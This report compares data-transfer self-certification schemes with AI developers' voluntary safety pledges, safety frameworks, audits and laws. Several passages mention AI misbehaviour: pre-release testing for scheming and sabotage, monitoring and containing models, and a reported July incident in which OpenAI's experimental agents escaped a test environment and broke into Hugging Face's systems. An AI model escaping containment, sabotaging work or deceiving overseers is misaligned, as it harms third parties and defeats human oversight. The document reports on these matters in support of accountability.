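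### Ten cases in thirteen years

The FTC brought no Safe Harbor cases before 2009. It had promised to give priority to complaints referred by European authorities, but it received none in the scheme's first ten years. It eventually decided to look for Safe Harbor violations in all its privacy investigations.

The FTC brought seven Safe Harbor cases in 2009, mostly against little-known firms such as Onyx Graphics and Collectify. One was against a California website that had falsely claimed to have registered and had also used fraudulent sales practices aimed at European consumers. The FTC shut it down. The agency brought no cases in 2010, two in 2011, against Google and Facebook, and one in 2012, against Myspace. By November 2013 it had brought no more, but it had announced "numerous investigations" and said that further cases would follow.

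Most of the ten cases concerned firms that had joined and then kept claiming membership without renewing it. This is the easiest breach to prove, because anyone can compare a firm's website with the public list. The FTC would have needed evidence from inside a firm to prove that it had misused data.

Penalties for a first offence were mild. The FTC's settlements barred firms from misrepresenting their privacy practices or their membership of such schemes. Google, Facebook and Myspace also had to set up privacy programmes and accept independent assessments for 20 years, so an outside audit came only after a firm was caught. In 2012, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over allegations that it had violated its FTC order, rather than for the original false claim.

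The bodies that heard complaints added little to the risk firms faced. TRUSTe received 881 requests in 2010, but only three led it to make a company change its privacy policy and website. Many requests to such bodies came from people who had forgotten their passwords. By late 2013, none of these bodies had referred a firm to the FTC for ignoring the body's decision.

### Why so many firms signed up

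If all seven firms the FTC pursued in 2009 were among the 206 that Connolly had found, about one false claimant in 30 faced a case that year. The true risk was probably lower, because his count left out current members that broke the principles.

The main benefit of claiming compliance was permission to receive data, which a firm had as long as it was on the list, whether or not anyone believed its claim. False claims by other members did not reduce this benefit, whereas in the earlier example of an industry with 100 firms, they reduced the value of every claim. If the permission was worth 10, claiming cost 1 and one false claim in 30 brought a penalty of 20, a dishonest firm would expect to gain about 8.3. An honest firm would gain 9, minus whatever it spent on complying. Fear of the penalty would therefore justify spending only about 0.7 on compliance.

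Some customers cared whether the claim was true. In April 2010, German data protection authorities told companies to check that American recipients followed the principles and, at a minimum, that their certification was still valid. Connolly told the European Parliament in 2013 that cloud computing providers generally complied with the main rules on disputes and enforcement. They also often had detailed contracts with their customers, so those customers could more easily hold them to their promises than most consumers could.

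The legal permission and the low risk of punishment cannot fully explain the growth in membership, because both existed from the start. Only 209 firms had joined by 2002, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU looks to plug leaking safe harbor*. The list reached 401 firms in November 2003, a total that disappointed the European Commission. Safe Harbor had 1,109 current members in 2008 and 3,246 in September 2013.

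The biggest change was probably that more firms needed the permission. Data flows across the Atlantic grew enormously over this period, and firms had time to learn that the scheme existed. By January 2010, about 50 companies were joining every month, according to IAPP's *Why are companies joining U.S.-EU Safe Harbor Privacy Framework* (2010). The FTC's first cases in 2009 did not stop the growth. No one seems to know what share of the American firms that received European data ever joined.

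### The Schrems judgments and the new checks

US government surveillance, rather than false claims, brought the scheme down. Leaks in 2013 revealed its scale, and the companies involved in PRISM, one of the surveillance programmes, all appeared to be Safe Harbor members. The Safe Harbor principles allowed exceptions where national security required them, so a member could hand over Europeans' data without breaking its promise.

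Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, challenged Facebook's transfers of data from Ireland to the United States. In 2015, in the Schrems case, the European Court of Justice annulled the decision behind Safe Harbor because of US surveillance and the lack of legal remedies for Europeans. The court allowed self-certification in principle, provided the system had effective ways to detect and punish breaches. All members lost the legal benefit, including those whose declarations were true. IAPP's *Five myths about Safe Harbor* notes that the American side of the scheme kept running for a time, with the same list and the same enforcer.

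A replacement called Privacy Shield followed in 2016. Firms still certified themselves every year and could still verify compliance in-house. But the Commerce Department promised to check more. It would confirm that applicants had registered with the complaints body they named, look for false claims by former members, and review some members' compliance on its own initiative. Europeans whose complaints were unresolved could go to binding arbitration. The court annulled Privacy Shield in 2020, again over surveillance and legal remedies.

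The current scheme, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from 2023 and keeps the same basic approach to checking firms. Its main changes concern government surveillance, including a new body to hear Europeans' complaints about American intelligence agencies. There seems to be no recent study of members as large as Connolly's, so it is hard to say whether the stricter checks have made self-declarations more accurate.

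### The framework in 2026

More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the Data Privacy Framework in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the Commerce Department, told a conference that month that a complaint would reach the FTC only if it could not be resolved by the company, then by an independent complaints body and, if necessary, through arbitration. This may settle individual disputes efficiently, but it means few complaints are likely to end in a deception case.

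The FTC's status has become a legal problem for the framework. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove an FTC commissioner without cause. noyb, whose honorary chair is Schrems, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that EU law requires an independent privacy regulator and that the framework therefore has no valid basis. Greenstein replied that the FTC could still enforce companies' public commitments. He may be right about its powers, but the president now has more influence over whether the FTC uses them.

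The framework remains in force. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, appealed to the European Court of Justice the following month, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). He was still waiting for a ruling in November 2026, and Schrems's lawyers had been drafting a separate challenge. If either case succeeds, members will lose the framework's legal benefit even if they have kept their promises.

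## AI companies' pledges to governments: many signatures, uneven evidence of compliance

Firms that joined Safe Harbor had to declare every year that they followed its principles. AI companies that sign safety pledges to governments promise to do certain things, but none of the three main pledges since 2023 requires them to state later whether they did. Outsiders have to work that out, mostly from what the companies publish.

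### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first pledge in July 2023 at the request of the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The pledge's eight commitments range from testing models for dangerous abilities to supporting research on climate change and cancer.

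The White House commitments cover only some of the models that signers release. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company could therefore keep releasing weaker models without the commitments applying to any of them. In September the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the signer's own best.

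In the sixth commitment, companies promise to publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what risks they pose. Companies can publish these reports without disclosing whether they have kept their other seven promises, and the White House set up no way to monitor any of the eight. The commitments remained in effect after the government rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. By their terms, they last until regulations on the same subjects come into force.

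### Scoring the 16 signers

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an extract from the original text. A company earned a point if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence that it met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest and named the commitments' ambiguous wording as a main source of disagreement.

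The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Subject | What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts try to make models do harm | 3 | 35% |
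| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | Guard the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking | Help people recognise AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
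| Research on societal risks | Study and reduce harms such as discrimination | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support useful research, training and public understanding | 3 | 35% |

The security row has two figures because the study's abstract gives an average of 17% and its results section gives 22.9%. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, but the tables give it full marks, which would account for the exact gap. The commitment ranks last on either figure.

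The watermarking score overstates the companies' compliance. Half of them made no audio or image models, and most of these got full marks because they had nothing to label. Without that commitment, the overall average would drop to about 47%. Some other points were easy to get. All 16 companies earned one for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for giving the government information that was not already public.

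### What a low score means

A company could meet 24 of the 30 indicators and still score only 40% if it published evidence for just 12 of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies promised to publish information about their compliance only in the sixth commitment. How much a missing document counts against a company therefore depends on the commitment.

Companies have the best excuse for not disclosing how they secure model weights, since a detailed description could help a thief. Still, at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so some disclosure is evidently possible. It is harder to explain why a company would not disclose that it rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, because the rewards only work if people know about them. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment, and most of them probably had no such scheme for their AI systems.

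A company that pledges to report publicly breaks that pledge if it publishes nothing. The average score for public reporting was 64%, and only Anthropic got full marks. These scores are the study's best evidence that companies broke promises, but they depend on how strictly the researchers read the text. For example, they gave no credit for a list of limitations that applied to AI in general rather than to the particular model.

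A high score can also mislead. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment did not define what protecting children involved, so Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even where a company's other conduct worked against that goal.

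The scores also don't measure what the pledge changed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary practices already fit the commitments better. The six top scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Companies with large safety teams may be more likely to sign early, join such a forum and publish a lot.

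### Companies that said they had kept their promises

Eight of the 16 signers had published some account of how they had acted on the commitments, although no rule required one. That is far higher than the share of firms that declared compliance with the ISSB Standards, but it is much easier for a company to claim it kept these promises. For example, a company that promises to "advance privacy" can cite almost any privacy project.

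Wang and colleagues rejected some of these accounts. Meta said that publishing material about its models met the commitment to share information. The researchers gave it credit for public reporting but not for information sharing, which they took to mean telling governments or competitors something the public did not know. Salesforce cited its scheme for rewarding people who find security flaws but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems. The White House had not defined what would satisfy either commitment, so neither company was necessarily dishonest.

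Anthropic's account was easier to check. It lists the company's commitments one by one, including those to other governments, and matches each with the actions Anthropic says it has taken. Wang and colleagues recommend the format to other companies, though they note that using it does not prove Anthropic complied.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were xAI, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, China's Zhipu, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies signed later.

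The Seoul text contains a promise that anyone can check. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, setting out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signers, including 10 of the original 16. xAI's was still a draft. METR's December 2025 update covered the same 12 companies. A count today would be harder to interpret, because some jurisdictions now require large developers to write or publish such documents.

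About four in ten signers missed a deadline they had publicly accepted, though they could have met it by posting a document online. They faced no formal penalty. The deadline may still have had some effect, since several companies published their frameworks in the weeks before the summit.

The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out their frameworks, except where that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial secrets. They agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether they follow their frameworks, so a company that uses no outsiders can keep this promise by saying so. The text does not require an audit or a statement of compliance, and no government body has the job of checking either.

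### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 countries' code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, part of the Hiroshima Process that they began in 2023, has 11 commitments. Companies have not signed it as they signed the White House and Seoul pledges. Instead, they can report through a framework that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, opened in February 2025. Participating companies answer a long questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers, but nobody audits them.

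A company can answer the questionnaire without declaring compliance, because it can truthfully reply that it does not do something. Readers would learn more from that answer than from a signature. They can also compare companies, because all of them answer the same questions. Wang and colleagues could compare companies on the White House commitments only after building their own rubric.

By September 2025, the OECD had 20 sets of answers to analyse. Any organisation that develops advanced AI may take part, so there is no list of companies that could have answered. One possible comparison group is the 23 companies that signed either the White House commitments or the Seoul commitments at the summit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sent answers, but so did Japanese companies that had signed neither pledge, such as Fujitsu, KDDI and NTT. The number of the 23 that reported must therefore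 be well below 20.

Filling in the questionnaire takes more work than signing a pledge, and a detailed answer gives critics something to check. Both could deter companies, and the answers probably reach fewer people than a signature does.

### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's term for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier pledges, attended the White House lunch but did not sign the accord (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Executives from AMD and Palantir also attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

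The accord describes four layers of control for any company that trains and deploys the most advanced models. First, internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, with particular attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

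The companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had promised them before, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. But neither of the earlier pledges called for companies to hire an outsider to examine their controls as a whole. The 2023 commitments called for outside experts only in testing models, and companies that signed the Seoul pledge did not have to involve outsiders at all.

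Under the accord, the external auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer could therefore pass with modest controls that all worked as designed, but might not pass with ambitious controls that had a few faults. An ISO 14001 certificate has the same limitation.

The signers do not have to publish the audit or declare that they comply. The National Law Review notes that the public may have to rely on the companies' own statements about whether they passed. The accord also sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and does not specify what a board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

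### Who the auditors will be

The accord lets each company choose its auditor and sets no qualifications, test of independence or method. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, argued in November that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. A firm might help design a company's controls and then evaluate them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and outside review of the assessors' work. Her firm sells AI assurance and would probably gain from such rules, but the National Law Review identifies the same omissions.

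The government has set up bodies faster than it has set criteria. In early October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days (until about 12 February 2027) to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force also created a working group on the accord and commissioned a report on AI risks that will cover "model control and accountability". The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

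The companies received their first deadlines on 3 December, when they met members of the task force. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What the signers agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
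| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

These dates make the accord easier to check, because by January outsiders can ask each company who its auditor is. But their order is odd, since a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. The board committee may then review compliance on the day those standards are due, too early for anyone to know how well the controls work. The task force's deadline comes after all of these.

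The announced milestones do not specify who the auditors will be or what qualifications they need. The signers have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so the companies under audit may write the criteria themselves. Trade associations did much the same with their environmental codes. Accountants are also trying to fill the gap. Desai describes a new service from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and an organisation called AIUC. The service combines an examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Companies can choose to buy it, but the accord does not require it.

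Finding enough auditors may be difficult. The specialists who know most about testing advanced models work mainly at small non-profits, such as METR and Apollo Research. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports open questions about who should fund them, how much access they will have and whom they will report to. Some signers have since given outside assessors access to their work, but each company negotiated its own terms.

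### The case for pledges

Governments can obtain a pledge far faster than they can pass a law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had the idea for the 2026 accord after a conversation at a state dinner and circulated a draft, and the six companies signed within about a week. Pledges can also span countries more easily than laws can. The Seoul signers, from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, could make the same promises despite their different legal systems.

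Pledges can also be flexible. The National Law Review suggests that a rule requiring effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than one that prescribes how to build a model. Companies can try several ways of meeting a loosely worded promise, and legislators can later adopt whatever works, so even a weak pledge could become a useful basis for law. The accord itself allows for this: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

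The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, adds that a public promise gives regulators something to enforce. The FTC could treat a broken commitment as deception, as it did with false claims about Safe Harbor. An auditor's report could also help a court decide whether a company had been reckless or had suffered a genuine accident.

Deception law is easier to apply to specific promises than to vague ones. It would be hard to prove that a company lacked "robust" controls, because the accord does not define the word, and much easier to prove that it had hired no auditor. Even then, missing a deadline does not make the original promise a lie, since the company may have meant to keep it. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company kept telling customers that an independent auditor checked its controls, because that would be a false statement about the present, like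 a lapsed Safe Harbor member's claim that it still belonged.

The FTC's chairman also helps lead the task force that is implementing the accord, so he may hear of broken promises sooner. But a case against a signer would embarrass the administration, which has presented the accord as proof that companies can police themselves.

### The case against them

Critics of the 2026 accord object to its wording. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that it lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Another Australian law professor, Jeannie Paterson, warned that self-regulation might produce only minimal safeguards. Experience with the 2023 commitments supports the complaint about vagueness, since even researchers who had studied the text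 closely disagreed at first on about a quarter of the scores.

Others doubt that a pledge can work against commercial pressure. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. A company that delays a model to fix a problem bears the cost of the delay, while a competitor that breaks the same promise may gain customers. Pledges also bind only those who sign. The Cato Institute asks what would happen if a new leading developer ignored the accord, and notes that smaller companies had no say in rules that may one day apply to them.

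It also objects that the accord does not define the government's powers, so officials could punish a company they disliked for failing to have "robust" controls, with little need to justify themselves.

Wang and colleagues worry that a pledge can create the illusion of action. They would keep pledges but give each commitment a specific goal, describe the evidence that would show it had been met, and fit the duties to each company's business. The Biden administration did some of this in a 2024 pledge on sexual images made without consent, which gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations because they run different platforms. Wang and colleagues also suggest that signers publish a report after six months on what they have done about each commitment. For the 2026 accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027, but its signers have not agreed to publish one.

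## AI developers' safety frameworks: who states compliance and who checks

AI companies that signed the Seoul pledge promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks. An investment firm that claims to comply with GIPS must meet rules that CFA Institute wrote, but an AI developer writes, interprets and can change its own framework. It can therefore comply either by improving its conduct or by lowering its requirements.

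### What the frameworks contain

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow roughly the same procedure. Each company picks a few severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and describes how capable a model would have to be to pose those risks. It then tests its models and adds safeguards when one reaches that level. The safeguards might include blocking dangerous answers and protecting the model's weights from theft.

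OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally did not state how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

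The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (v3.1, April 2026) raised the level of security for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk judged the new version an improvement overall but called its new governance section thin. Google DeepMind still relies mostly on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

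Anthropic changed the form of its framework in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which separates its recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans. The company publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals, and Risk Reports that estimate the danger from all the models it has deployed. The goals vary in difficulty. One was to launch certain research projects, and about five weeks later Anthropic reported launching them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

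### How companies change their own rules

Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from 2026. Many of the changes were small, but some came just before they mattered. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

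OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Under the new version, it would consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical"-risk model if a rival had already released something similar.

The most disputed change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training of more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and a board member said more flexible responses were better than a binary trigger, according to Semafor.

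Anthropic's reasoning has some merit. A company that paused alone would lose customers and perhaps researchers to rivals, and developers with weaker safeguards might then build the most advanced models. The objection is that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and it would hurt because of competition. Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise in 2023.

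The change also made the policy harder to check. Previously, outsiders could ask whether a model had reached the trigger and, if so, whether training had stopped. After the change, Anthropic could keep training and still comply by publishing a Risk Report explaining why it considered the danger acceptable. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but this did not require it to do so.

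Other parts of the rewrite made Anthropic easier for outsiders to scrutinize. Version 3.0 includes a procedure for external review of Risk Reports. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request such a review, and Anthropic has needed its approval for the choice of reviewers. Anthropic also gave employees more ways to report suspected violations of the policy. Readers may therefore learn more about Anthropic's conduct than before, even though the company has promised less.

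### What developers state about a new model

Developers often refer to their frameworks when they announce a model, but they usually report a narrower conclusion than full compliance.

| Developer | What it states | Who is responsible | Outside involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether a model has crossed a particular threshold | A Responsible Scaling Officer, among others | Reviews of some sections of its Risk Reports |
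| OpenAI | Which level of capability a model has reached or may have reached | An internal safety group advises and company leaders decide | Tests that supplement OpenAI's own |
| Google DeepMind | How a model performed in tests for dangerous capabilities | Internal decision-makers | "Where required or appropriate" |

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue goals of their own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. It admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

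In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in cyberattacks for Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the evidence had added urgency to the company's work on monitoring and containing models during training.

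Both statements concern only one threshold. A company could classify a model correctly and still have tested it late, skipped a required safeguard or failed to inform its board. No leading developer seems to publish a signed statement with each release confirming that it met every requirement of its framework. Responsible Care required chief executives to sign a yearly self-assessment even at first, when it had no compulsory audit.

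Outsiders test many new models. OpenAI says independent testers examined GPT-5 for skills such as deception and hacking, in addition to the evaluations under its own framework. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that the non-profit tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage before the model's release in July 2026. These testers can contradict a company's conclusions about a model, but they do not check whether the company followed its own procedures.

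Meta and xAI also have frameworks and are among the 12 developers covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. None of the 12 is Chinese, although China's Zhipu signed the Seoul pledge. A developer without a framework has nothing to declare compliance with, so the lack of a declaration is little evidence of how carefully it tests its models.

### The shortfalls Anthropic admitted

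Anthropic has published the clearest account of a developer failing to follow its own safety framework. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the framework and reported four shortfalls.

| What went wrong | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months and clarified how to measure it |
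| It replaced the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required | Rewrote the passage |
| Some tests omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model | Began tracking such gaps |
| Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin in the policy | Noted in the new policy that it could not yet predict such margins confidently |

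In three of the four cases, the remedy included new wording. Anthropic argued that the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests, and it may have been right. But Anthropic itself chose which shortfalls to report and judged that all four posed minimal risk, and readers cannot tell whether the list was complete.

A company that admits small failures may be more careful than one that admits none. If readers treated Anthropic's list as evidence that its rivals had complied better, they would penalise honesty and give companies another reason to avoid detailed self-assessments.

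### METR's review of one threshold

An outsider has closely examined at least one of Anthropic's conclusions. The company's policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR, the non-profit that had counted the frameworks, also read the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company also said the true figure might plausibly exceed two overall. One of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. If capabilities had previously improved by 10 points a year on some scale, this indicator would put the new rate at 19.7 points a year,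 compared with a threshold of 20.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the review also concluded that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration in AI development. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that, on her reading, the threshold "has already been crossed".

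The disagreement is hard to settle because even a precise-looking number can be as hard to check as a vague phrase if nobody can measure it accurately. METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had compared progress with an earlier period, 2018 to 2024, in version 3.0 of its policy, so the two factors are not interchangeable.

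Readers also can't see most of the information METR's evaluators had found most useful. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In early November he promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

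METR's review was closer to an audit of a compliance claim than most outside testing of AI models is. METR had Anthropic's private data, interviewed its staff, and could publish a conclusion unfavorable to the company. But it reviewed only one section of one report and gave no opinion on whether Anthropic had followed the rest of its policy.

### What the law adds in California, New York and Europe

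Governments have started to give these frameworks legal force. Developers' own documents served as a basis for rules in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. A developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

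SB 53 still allows a developer to change its framework, but if the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not require an audit. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors and, when they release a new model, report the extent to which outsiders helped assess it. A developer that uses few outsiders can comply by saying so, as under the Seoul pledge.

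SB 53 gives developers little reason to add a broad declaration of compliance. A company that broke its framework could be penalised for that, and if it had also declared full compliance, the false statement could be a second violation. The law may also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, because specific promises are easier to enforce.

OpenAI describes its legal duties and its wider promises in separate documents. In May 2026, it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law required. Separating the two helps regulators find what they need, but it may make the promises in the Preparedness Framework harder to enforce.

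Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and lets the state penalise them for false statements. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also creating an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither law requires an outside audit of compliance.

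The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires more than the state laws do. Signatories must give their framework to the EU's AI Office and assess at least once a year whether they have followed it, including any failures and the reasons for them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on this assessment. The assessment goes to the regulator, so the public may never see the results.

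The safety chapter also calls for independent evaluators to assess the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. The evaluators assess the model and its safeguards, not the company's compliance with its whole framework. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the underlying law.

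### California's case against OpenAI

State officials can also use older laws against deception. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part over two and a half days (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

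Bonta brought one claim under the state's unfair competition law and another for public nuisance. The first alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing. He is asking for fines of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. He is also asking for two remedies that could matter much more, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order to change OpenAI's practices.

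OpenAI responded that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The case resembles the SEC's action against ZPR, the investment firm that falsely claimed to comply with GIPS, because both depend partly on what a company told the public. But California will have to rely on broader statements about safety, which are harder to prove false than a claim to have met a named standard. California also began investigating only after an attack that OpenAI itself had announced, and a company that broke its framework without such an incident would be much harder to catch.

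### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the audits that are now missing. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Large developers would have to write, follow and publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and undergo an independent compliance audit every year, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

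The bill also addresses the problem of companies writing their own rules. The government would license independent organisations to judge whether each very large developer's framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it. If these verifiers were strict, a developer could no longer pass by setting itself easy requirements. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises this approach because Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law.

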